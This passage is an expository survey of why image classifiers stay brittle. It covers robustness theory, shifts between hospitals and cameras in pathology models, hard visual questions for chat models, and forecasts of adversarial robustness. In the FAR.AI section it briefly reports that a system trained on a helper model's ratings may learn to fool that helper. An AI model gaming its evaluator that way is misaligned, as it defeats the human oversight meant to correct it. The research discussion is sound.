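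### The number of parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how large a model must be to fit its training data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A classifier with a small Lipschitz constant resists small attacks, because a small change to the image can change its output only slightly.

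Suppose that a model with p parameters trains on n examples of d numbers each. Some of the variation in the labels is noise that no classifier could predict, and σ² is its average size. If the model's average squared error on the training set falls below σ² by an amount m, then, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

Lipschitz constant ≥ (m / σ) × √(nd / p)

A model with about n parameters can fit n data points of dimension d, but its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of √d. It needs about nd parameters, d times as many, to keep the constant small.

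The argument behind the bound has three steps:

1. Take one smooth function, with Lipschitz constant L, and n random labels. In high dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so the chance that it matches all the labels is at most about exp(−nd / L²).
2. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) functions that differ noticeably from one another.
3. For one of them to fit the data, p must therefore be at least about nd / L².

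The theorem assumes that the inputs have isoperimetry, the property used in step 1, or come from a mixture of sources that have it. It also assumes that the labels contain noise and that the parameters are not extremely large.

Bubeck and Sellke applied the bound to real datasets in a discussion they called highly speculative. The full ImageNet has about 1.4 × 10^7 images of about 2 × 10^5 numbers each. Photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have numbers, so they assumed an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller. That gives 1.4 × 10^7 × 2 × 10^3, or about 3 × 10^10 parameters. ImageNet networks trained for robustness at the time had 10^8 to 10^9, so they raised the possibility that these networks were too small to be robust. For MNIST, the same reasoning gives 10^6 to 10^7 parameters. In earlier experiments, robust accuracy on MNIST had jumped from 10% to 90% at about 2 ×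 10^5 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 × 10^6.

Adding training images (n) without adding parameters (p) raises the minimum Lipschitz constant, provided that the network still fits the noise in the labels. Developers therefore have to increase data and parameters together, which is also how the CIFAR-10 scaling law divides computation. The bound does not apply to a network that stops training before it fits the noise, but it still applies to a small network trained to imitate a large one, unless the large one is exponentially large.

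The bound shows that size is necessary under these assumptions, but not that it is sufficient. Bubeck and Sellke showed that n(d + 1) parameters are enough for a smooth fit to exist. Their function stores every training example and puts a small bump around it, with a height equal to the label. It returns zero for any input far from all the training examples, so it would be useless on new pictures. A smooth fit to the training set differs from correct answers on attacked test images, and Bubeck and Sellke described the relation between the two as an open problem.

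*The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to classifiers and derives a similar requirement of about nd parameters. Bubeck and Sellke had mainly analysed models that predict a number. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption about the inputs and concludes that about n parameters may be enough for some data. The estimate of 3 × 10^10 parameters for ImageNet therefore depends on whether photographs satisfy isoperimetry at the assumed dimension, which nobody has established.

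### Errors close to every image

Other theorists asked whether adversarial examples would remain even with unlimited data and parameters. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. One network trained on 50 million points and made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. An attack still found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

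They proved that this had to happen to any classifier that makes some mistakes. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest mistake is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal curve. With 1% of the sphere wrong and 500 dimensions, this is 2.33 / 22.4, or about 0.10.

Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever way the equator is drawn. A model's mistakes are farthest from the other points when they form a cap around one pole. But even a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches nearly to the equator, so most points are close to a mistake.

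On this problem, robustness improves very slowly as accuracy rises. Doubling the distance to the nearest error from 0.10 to 0.20 requires cutting the error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000. Only a classifier with no errors avoids this limit. One simple network, whose design suited the spheres, reached zero error when it trained on a continual supply of new points. When it trained on only a million points, its estimated error rate was about 10^-20, and attacks still worked.

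Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that covers perfect classifiers too. Their images are points in a cube, with every colour value between 0 and 1. For a class c, let U be the highest density that its images reach anywhere in the cube, where U = 1 means that they spread evenly over all of it. Suppose that the classifier assigns no more than half the cube to c. Then the chance that it misclassifies a random image from c, or that a change of length ε or less would make it do so, is at least

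1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Length here is straight-line distance. An attack that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has length 1.74. If U = 1, the formula implies that at most about one image in two billion is safe from changes of that length.

Real classes are far from U = 1, because images spread evenly over the cube would look like television static. If a class were spread evenly over a smaller cube, with sides just 1% shorter, U would be about 26 trillion and the formula would give a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Photographs of cats occupy a far smaller region still. The theorem is also weaker for the usual kind of attack, which limits the change to each colour value, than for attacks that limit the total distance.

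Shafahi and colleagues drew the same distinction with an experiment on resolution. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this doesn't change the best possible robustness if the size of the attack grows in proportion. Enlarged digits with 3,136 pixel values were also far easier to defend than CIFAR-10 images with 3,072. They concluded that image complexity matters more than dimension, and that the limits on robustness for complex classes may be much worse than intuition suggests. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) points to a complementary proof that robust classifiers can exist when each class occupies a small enough region.

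Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of mistakes that covers 1% of MNIST and lies an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had mistakes at a distance of 1.3, about five times closer than the geometry of the data required.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, did the same for CIFAR-10. They searched for a flat boundary through the space of images that left a fixed share of images on the wrong side and let an attack push as few others as possible across it. With attacks of size 8/255, more than 93% of images could not be pushed across. This geometric limit therefore does not explain why the best networks classify only about 75% of images correctly under such attacks.

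Their result comes from a set of images, not a classifier, and nobody has built a network whose mistakes lie behind such a convenient boundary. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that a realistic estimate must also account for how unsure people are about each image's label. The measurements still weaken the claim that high dimension alone makes adversarial examples unavoidable for photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that the sphere result alone probably does not explain practical attacks.

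### Predictive patterns that people do not see

If robust classifiers are geometrically possible, something else must explain why ordinary training does not find them. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, averaging more examples makes a classifier robust, without any attacks in training. But ordinary training on hundreds of millions of photographs has not made classifiers robust.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, although people cannot see them. It defined a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can reverse the correlation. Ordinary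 training does not favour robust features over non-robust ones, so a network learns both kinds.

They tested the idea by relabelling a training set:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Change the image very slightly, until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. A person still sees a dog.
3. Label the altered image "cat", and repeat for the whole training set, so that to a person the labels all look wrong.
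4. Train a new network on these images, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

They chose the new classes either at random or by a fixed rule under which, for example, every dog became a cat. The table gives accuracy on the unaltered test photographs. Restricted ImageNet is a simplified version of ImageNet, unrelated to the ImageNet-R set of paintings and sculptures.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
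|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule version is the harder test, because the visible features in its training set are paired with the wrong labels. A network that learned only that things shaped like dogs are cats would get almost every real dog wrong. The score of 43.7% means the new network picked up the faint cat patterns that the attack added, and that the same patterns occur in real photographs of cats.

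Ilyas and colleagues also built new training images that kept only the features an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy under attack. A network trained on images built from an ordinary network's features was accurate but had almost no robustness.

These experiments also suggest that adversarial images transfer between networks because networks trained on similar photographs learn similar faint patterns. Szegedy and colleagues had found such transfer between networks trained on separate halves of a training set. In the 2019 tests, the network designs that learned best from the fixed-rule images were also the ones that another network's adversarial images fooled most often.

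On this account, more data of the same kind should not help, as in the stars and moons example. There, the link between position and label was an accident of the training set, whereas these patterns also predict labels in new photographs from the same source. Adversarial training penalizes a network for relying on the patterns, because the attacker reverses them during training. That would explain why extra images and parameters have raised robust accuracy in networks trained on attacks, while ordinary networks of any size score close to zero.

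The experiments show that such patterns exist and are enough for moderate accuracy, but not that they cause every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cited Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that do not use these patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions Ilyas and colleagues' interpretation by comparing the patterns across different ways of training networks.

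### The images a network accepts as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues looked at how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to one class. They collected images that a network labelled "cat", say, with more than 90% confidence. Each sample started as random noise, and a program followed the gradient until the network's confidence passed the threshold. They then estimated how many independent directions the samples varied in, using the participation ratio:

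dimension = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one direction. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10² / 10 = 10.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. Natural photographs of a class varied in about 10 by the same measure, and in about 20 by a method based on distances between neighbouring samples. Most of the samples the network classified as cats looked like noise to people.

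To connect this to attacks, Salvatore and colleagues worked out how far a random image lies from such a region in a simple case. They assumed that the region is an ellipsoid of dimension d, with a random centre and a typical radius R, inside a cube of dimension D. The average squared distance is then approximately

(D − d) / 6 + max(0, √(d / 6) − R)²

The average squared difference between two random points in the cube is 1/6 in each of the D directions. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d of those directions, so it can't reduce the distance there, which gives the first term, (D − d)/6. The second term is the distance that its radius doesn't cover in the other d directions. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the first term falls from 509 when d = 20 to 2 when d = 3,060. In a simulation, the total squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional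 ones.

This derivation applies to ellipsoids, and no network's "cat" region is known to be one. It is also more convincing about the direction of the effect than about its size, because an attack at 8/255 covers a squared distance of at most 3, far less than 50.

The evidence from real networks is correlational. Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, Salvatore and colleagues found that those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions. Random images also lay further from those regions. Their squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and close to zero for the highest-dimensional. Distances from real photographs followed the same pattern. Even in the most robust networks, the regions had about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for photographs. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, a few samples from the lowest-dimensional classes, such as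 horse and deer, looked like the animals.

Scaling without adversarial training did not remove the mismatch. For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues collected images whose similarity to a phrase was at least 0.6. The table compares CLIP's regions with those of other networks, using the participation ratio for all of them.

| Network | Possible dimensions | Network's region | Natural photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
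| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | more than 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | more than 135,000 | about 20 |

CLIP's region for a string of random letters was as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom". The threshold for the CLIP samples was 0.6, but real photographs usually reach only about 0.3 for a simple phrase such as "an image of a cat". The samples therefore match their phrases much more closely than real photographs do, which complicates comparing the two.

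Salvatore and colleagues believe that the excess dimensions are the fundamental cause of adversarial examples, but the results from the 18 networks do not establish this. Their sampling method makes some correlation between dimension and fragility likely even if the excess dimensions are not the cause. If a tiny change can turn any noise image into a "cat", the samples will be nearly as spread out as the original noise, and the measured dimension will be close to the maximum. The dimension may then be another measure of fragility, not a separate cause of it. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to shrink these regions. Training a network to shrink them, without showing it any attacked images, would be a more direct test.

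## Hospitals, roads and everyday questions: tests outside ImageNet

The theorems concern artificial data, and most of the photographs in the new test sets came from the web or from people's homes. Developers also use vision models on tissue slides, satellite images and pictures from unattended cameras, which look little like web photographs. Networks with higher ImageNet scores did hardly any better than those with lower scores on several such tasks.

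### Hospitals and cameras missing from the training data

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets, each with a distribution shift that arises in practice. In most of them, a model is trained on examples from some sources and tested on examples from others.

The hospital dataset has 455,954 small patches of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients at five hospitals. The model decides whether a patch contains tumour, and it is tested on patches from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. Laboratories stain tissue to make it easier to examine, and the colours vary between laboratories. Earlier work had suggested that this colour variation was the main difference between the hospitals' slides.

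The wildlife dataset has 203,029 photographs of 182 species, taken by 323 fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. The training photographs come from more than 200 of these cameras, and the test photographs come from others. Lighting, camera angle, vegetation and the mix of animals vary from camera to camera. The score, macro F1, gives every species equal weight, so a model cannot do well by recognising only the common animals.

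Koh and colleagues found that, on every dataset, models trained in the standard way did substantially worse on the shifted test than on examples like those in training. Existing methods for handling distribution shift did not close the gap. One model identified building and land use from satellite images with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas but 32.8% in Africa, which had far fewer training images.

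Koh and colleagues kept only shifts that caused a large drop in performance, so the ten WILDS datasets are not a fair sample of practical tasks. They tried others that did not, including object recognition in driving scenes from new locations. WILDS therefore shows that ordinary changes of hospital or camera can cause large failures, but not how often they do.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* found that increasing model size alone did not improve performance on the hospital slides. Large pretrained models differ in training data as well as size, and the evidence on them is more mixed.

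### ImageNet progress on six practical tasks

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, took 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% and trained each further on six practical tasks. They chose datasets that specialists had collected for a specific purpose and carefully tuned every network for each one.

The table gives the slope of the line relating each task's score to ImageNet accuracy, for networks above 70% on ImageNet. All scores run from 0 to 100, so a slope of 0.11 means that a network scoring ten points higher on ImageNet tends to score 1.1 points higher on the task.

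| Task | Slope | Gain for ten more points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 2.9 |
| Naming animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| Detecting melanoma in pictures of skin | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Diagnosing disease in cassava leaves | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Grading eye disease caused by diabetes | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Classifying land use in satellite images | 0.00 | 0.0 |

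A flat line can mean that a task is nearly solved, as it does for the satellite images, where every network above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%. The eye disease task still had room for improvement. It is scored by agreement with clinicians, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. With larger images, extra data and more varied alterations to the training pictures, a ResNet-50 reached 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152 reached 0.890. A single model in the winning competition entry reached 0.927. The extra data and training methods accounted for at least 0.03 of the two networks' scores, while more layers did not improve the result.

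An earlier study by Kornblith and others found that ImageNet accuracy predicted success on 12 other datasets very well. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt traced all 12 datasets to the web. They conjectured that a very large model trained on a very large web collection can do well on almost any test gathered from the web, because the test pictures resemble its training data. There is no such guarantee for microscope slides or eye scans, even for a model trained on the entire web.

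Their tests of CLIP support part of this conjecture. The largest CLIP model beat all 19 earlier networks. To separate the effect of the training data, they compared CLIP models with ImageNet networks of the same design. Training on web pictures helped on the camera-trap, protein and cassava tasks, but not consistently on the other three. The critics would have expected more web data to help on fewer tasks, because cell images look little like typical web photographs.

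All these networks trained on labelled pictures from the task itself, so the study measures how useful ImageNet progress is, not how well a model performs on pictures from an unfamiliar source. In the wildlife task, the test photographs came from the same camera locations as the training ones, so CLIP's success there does not show that it would do as well with the new cameras in WILDS.

### Hospital signatures in large pathology models

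Pathology foundation models are large networks that learn from unlabelled tissue slides. A developer can train a small classifier on top of one using few labelled examples. Developers have scaled these models up much as others scaled CLIP, but a typical model learned from slides collected at one or a few institutions.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten of these models and found that all of them strongly represented which hospital a slide came from. The tissue and cancer type outweighed the hospital in only one, and only slightly. When classifiers built on the models named the wrong cancer type, the cause was often a resemblance to slides of another cancer from the same hospital. The pneumonia detector that Geirhos and colleagues described had the same weakness.

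In July 2026 Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 models on slides from Camelyon, the project that also supplied the hospital slides in WILDS. Each model turns a patch of tissue into a list of numbers, and patches with similar lists count as neighbours. The researchers predicted whether each patch was tumour or normal tissue from the majority among its 11 nearest neighbours, and predicted its hospital the same way. The predictions were right 93% to 99% of the time for tissue type and 91% to 100% for the hospital.

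To find out which signal was stronger, they measured two distances for every patch. For a tumour patch from hospital A, these are the average distance to the five nearest tumour patches from other hospitals and the average distance to the five nearest healthy patches from hospital A. If the healthy patches are closer, the hospital signal is stronger. The last column of the table gives the share of patches for which the hospital signal was stronger. The sizes come from *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026).

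| Model | Parameters | Tumour recognised | Hospital recognised | Hospital outweighs disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 600 to 700 million | 98.8% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| H-optimus-0 | Over 1 billion | 98.2% | 96.5% | 31.5% |
| UNI2-h | 600 to 700 million | 98.6% | 98.6% | 37.0% |
| Prov-GigaPath | Over 1 billion | 97.9% | 99.0% | 47.0% |
| UNI | 80 to 300 million | 98.2% | 99.9% | 65.1% |
| Hibou-L | 80 to 300 million | 97.1% | 100% | 99.3% |

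All six models recognise tumours almost equally well, so a test on images from familiar hospitals would hardly separate them. Yet the hospital outweighs the disease for about one patch in eight in Virchow2 and for nearly every patch in Hibou-L. A version of DINOv2 trained on general photographs had a better typical margin than 11 of the 20 pathology models, although it was the worst at recognising tumours. The shortcut does harm when the training data link hospital with diagnosis, and Grisi and colleagues also found that models with better margins lost less accuracy in that case.

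The smallest models in the table do worst, but those with over a billion parameters do worse than Virchow2. Yajnik and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they altered slides from four datasets with blur, noise, stain changes and other distortions. Twelve pathology models withstood the changes better than older networks, but the gains levelled off beyond about 300 to 600 million parameters. The models differ in design and training data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Yajnik and colleagues also simulated the changes, whereas Grisi and colleagues used slides from different hospitals.

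*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) targeted the hospital signal. Its data came from neighbouring slices of the same tissue samples, which a laboratory had stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven devices. The training task resembles CLIP's, with a second scan in place of the caption. The network sees a patch under one combination of stain and scanner, and has to find the same spot among 900 patches that all share another combination. Stain and scanner don't distinguish these 900 patches from one another, so the network has to rely on the tissue.

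Training adjusted the equivalent of less than 5% of each model's parameters, and the best results came within 200 steps. The researchers tested the seven models on slides from several hospitals. They counted neighbours with the same diagnosis from another hospital and neighbours with another diagnosis from the same hospital. The share of the first kind rose in every model, from 47% to 84% in the weakest. They had used this test to choose when to stop training, which inflates the result. However, all seven models also got better at finding the matching spot on scanners and stains kept out of training. Ordinary accuracy in the hospital tests barely changed.

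The repair needed matched slides but not a larger model. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* supports this. It tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours and found them encouragingly robust to changes of stain and scanner, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains.

A good overall score can hide a practical problem. The November 2026 paper cites an experiment in which researchers digitised the same slides on different scanners. The models ranked the patients about as well on each scanner, but the probabilities they assigned changed. If a hospital sends every patient above 50% for further tests, a patient given 52% on one scanner might get 47% on another and miss those tests.

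### Easy questions about pictures

General chat models answer questions about pictures of any kind, so there is no single training source to compare them with. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 such models on 544 questions that most people find easy, some in text and some about images. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

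The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then asked each question four times and counted a family as passed only if all 16 answers were right. On average, the models passed 85.8% of families. If mistakes fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would pass about 61%. The actual rate is higher, which suggests that the mistakes cluster in particular families.

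Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less there than on text. The 73% is a share of errors, not an error rate for vision, and depends partly on how many questions involve pictures. The results also depend on how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models, all from the first half of 2026, got it wrong at least once in four tries. ImageNet-A used a much harsher filter of the same kind, and later models soon recovered much of the lost accuracy.

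Other tests from late 2026 found much larger gaps. On the intuitive visual puzzles in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), people scored 93.1% and the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. *HumanSightBench* (2026) addresses the worry about filtering, because its makers chose 2,876 questions for being easy for people, regardless of how models did, and current models still showed consistent weaknesses.

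The far larger models of 2026 still make mistakes on these questions, which are about pictures that people find simple. The questions test counting, tracking and reading detail more than naming an object in an odd position, so the mistakes do not show that the failures of 2019 persist.

### Waymo and the freeway closures

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reported that the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. A widely shared video also showed one trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the restriction stays until the company corrects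 the problems.

Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance, according to the company's published comparisons.

Both can be true, because a crash rate averages over all driving, and construction closures are a small part of that. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues had named rare road scenes as a problem that existing datasets had not solved. But a car may enter a closed lane because it fails to recognise the cones, or because it recognises them and plans the wrong path. The regulator's reported finding covers the cars' behaviour, not its technical cause, so the ban is not evidence for or against brittle vision.

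## Forecasts with numbers and dates

Almost none of the claims about brittleness came with a number or a date. No test result could refute Chollet's remark that deep networks have no fix for their brittleness, since some new network will always make mistakes. Carlini, a security researcher, complained in *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024) that people with confident opinions about AI usually make claims nobody can refute, such as that AI can never reason, rather than testable ones like "AI will never beat a human at Go". Carlini wanted people to give probabilities, or ranges they were 90% sure of, and to check them every year. A few forecasters have done something like this for vision models.

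### The Hypermind contest

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on AI progress from the forecasting platform Hypermind. Entrants predicted the best score any system would reach on each of four tests by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The language tests were MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The vision tests were Something Something v2, a video recognition test, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

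Between 60 and 70 people took part. They gave probability distributions instead of single figures, and Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect to earn most by reporting what they really believe. Under one such rule, the penalty is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects an average penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, and 0.25 for reporting 90% to look confident.

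The rewards were small. The prize pool was $30,000 for six questions (two were about countries' use of computation), and only $3,000 of it was for 2022. If the $3,000 was split equally among the questions, the average entrant could expect about $8 per question.

| Test | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
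| General knowledge (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Video recognition (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Robustness was the only test on which the forecasters were too optimistic, but only modestly. The robustness result and the other vision result fell inside their 90% ranges, though near the edges, while the mathematics and general knowledge results fell outside. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution an entrant could draw, so some of the ranges were probably narrower than the entrants wanted.

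The forecasters expected the RobustBench record to rise 4.5 points, from 65.87% in 2020 to 70.4%, but it rose only 0.7. The record passed 70.4% in 2023, about a year later than forecast, when it reached 71.07%. It has since risen to about 75%, a gain of roughly two points a year from June 2022.

Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who entered the contest, expected slower progress than the crowd on all four tests. His extra caution was justified for robustness but not for the other three. Anyone who doubted all forecasts of rapid progress would have seemed to foresee the difficulty of adversarial attacks without knowing anything particular about them. To show foresight about brittleness itself, an entrant would have had to expect fast progress in language and slow progress in robustness, and the crowd expected neither.

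Steinhardt found the pattern somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI systems were gaining abilities quickly and safety properties slowly. When he reviewed the forecasts for 2023, he scored only those on mathematics and general knowledge, where the best results had reached 69.6% and 86.4%.

### What a record on CIFAR-10 can show about scaling

The contest used the best scores published by a set date, so its results depended partly on when people published. Google published its paper on Minerva, a language model trained further on mathematical text, on that date. Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH, where the previous record was about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the best MATH score would have been about six points below its forecast, and robustness would not have been the only area to fall short.

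Researchers had also scaled up models by very different amounts for the four tests. Even in 2023 the largest adversarially trained networks were hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3, so slow progress on CIFAR-10 in 2022 is weak evidence that scaling fails. When Wang and colleagues trained a billion-parameter network on web images, robust accuracy on ImageNet rose by 11 points.

CIFAR-10 also covers only a small part of the brittleness the critics had in mind. The forecasters were not asked about ObjectNet or ImageNet-A, where CLIP-style models had just made large gains. A question about either test would probably have had a very different result from the one about attacks.

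The record is better evidence for a narrower claim, that general progress in AI did not bring comparable gains in robustness, at least between 2020 and 2023. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about five points in that period, while the best score on MATH rose from 6.9% in 2021 to 69.6% in June 2023. The robust accuracy scores are comparable over time because the attack and its budget stayed the same.

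### FAR.AI's three probabilities

In March 2023, researchers at the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that resistance to attack could keep lagging behind average performance even as AI systems became more capable than people. An obvious reply is that attacks work because today's systems are not very good, and that a system with human-level ability would resist them.

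"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" reports an experiment with KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. KataGo lost 97% of its games to an opponent trained specifically to beat it, using less than 14% of the computation that went into KataGo. The opponent still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, thousands of times more than it needs to play at a strongly superhuman level. The researchers chose Go because they expected its programs to be unusually hard to exploit, since training a program by having it play to win directly rewards resisting opponents.

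For image classifiers, they pointed to a "robustness tax". DensePure, one of the best defences of 2022, classified 84% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, a level that ordinary networks had reached four years earlier. The tax persisted after their article was published. In July 2026, Bunzel found that every robust CIFAR-10 network tested scored 4.8 to 7.8 points lower on unaltered images than an ordinary network of the same design.

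FAR.AI's researchers gave a 20% probability that the problem would be solved before transformative AI, meaning systems so capable that a large part of the world economy depends on them. They gave a 45% probability that it would be solved afterwards and 35% that it would never be solved.

The 45% forecast rests on expected growth in money and research effort. Few people lose large sums to attacks on AI now, but once much of the economy depends on AI, spending on defence could grow by orders of magnitude, and AI systems could do part of the research. There is a precedent in cryptography, where codebreakers kept pace with codemakers for decades. The DES cipher of 1975 was broken in 1999, but its successor AES, adopted in 2001, remains secure. The case for "never" is that better AI helps attackers as well as defenders, and that human intelligence has not made people immune to manipulation.

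None of the three probabilities has a date, and no observation could confirm "never". The definition of a solution makes the forecasts even harder to score. FAR.AI counted the problem as solved once nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, so a network could misclassify a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images and still meet this standard. One reader pointed out that the definition also doesn't distinguish "cannot be exploited" from "will not be exploited", since a system that nobody dares to attack would count as robust.

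For people who expect transformative AI soon, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes a solution as unlikely within the next decade, meaning before 2033. The paper also says it would be surprising if the systems of 2040 were still vulnerable to the attacks of 2020. AutoAttack, which dates from 2020, still defeats the best CIFAR-10 networks on about a quarter of images. At two percentage points a year, robust accuracy would reach 90% around 2034, but Bartoldson and colleagues expect it to level off at 90%, so the last few points would probably take much longer.

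FAR.AI also proposed testing whether the lag would grow by comparing how fast robustness and ordinary performance improve with scale. The gap should widen if robustness improves more slowly and close if it improves faster. The evidence since then is mixed. Debenedetti and colleagues found smaller returns to computation in adversarial training than in standard training, which points to a widening gap. On ImageNet, however, the gap has narrowed, because Wang and colleagues raised the best robust accuracy by 11 points, while the best ordinary accuracy was already 91.0% when FAR.AI published and could rise by nine points at most.

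That ceiling makes ImageNet a favourable case for the optimists. FAR.AI's researchers called image classification a poor stand-in for transformative AI. They worried mainly about helper models, which developers use to judge a larger system's answers during training. A system trained to get high ratings from a helper may learn to fool it instead.

One reader objected that a helper doesn't need to withstand every possible input. As long as people keep checking its answers and correcting it, each trick the larger system finds soon stops working, so weak robustness only means that more human feedback is needed. In the reader's experience, larger models needed less feedback. One of the article's writers replied that the amount of feedback needed could become exponential if people had to correct most tricks one at a time. Yuille and Liu's argument also depends on how well a network generalises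 from a few cases.

### Metaculus

The combined forecasts of volunteers on the website Metaculus have done well on short-range questions about ordinary image classifiers. In *What will the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet be*, 48 forecasters expected the best accuracy to be 87% in January 2022, and it was 88.3%. In *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2021), 33 forecasters predicted an index value of 131 for February 2023, nearly two years ahead, and the result was 128.94.

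Metaculus' question *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?*, which drew 77 forecasters, concerned a much harder kind of robustness than the Hypermind contest did. Unrestricted adversaries have no limit on how much they may change an image. They may rotate a picture, photograph an object from a strange angle or search for a natural photo that the network gets wrong, as long as people would still agree on what it shows. In one contest of this kind, the task was only to tell clear pictures of birds from clear pictures of bicycles, but it was difficult because the attackers were free to choose the picture.

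The crowd's median date was August 25, 2026. The crowd gave a 25% chance to dates before late July 2024 and a 25% chance to dates after early July 2029, including 16.7% after the end of 2030. Once 79 people had forecast, the Metaculus median was September 2, 2026. A later Metaculus estimate was November 13, 2027. There were still 79 forecasters then, so a few people revising their answers could have caused the change.

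August and September 2026 have passed, and the best networks still often fail against attackers who may change each colour value by only 3%. An unrestricted attacker can make those changes and others. Half of all well-calibrated medians should turn out too early, so one miss does not show that the forecasters were careless. The same site's crowd had been among the most accurate groups on mathematics and general knowledge in June 2023, ahead of the AI experts and generalist forecasters whom Steinhardt compared with it, but its good record on language did not extend to this question.

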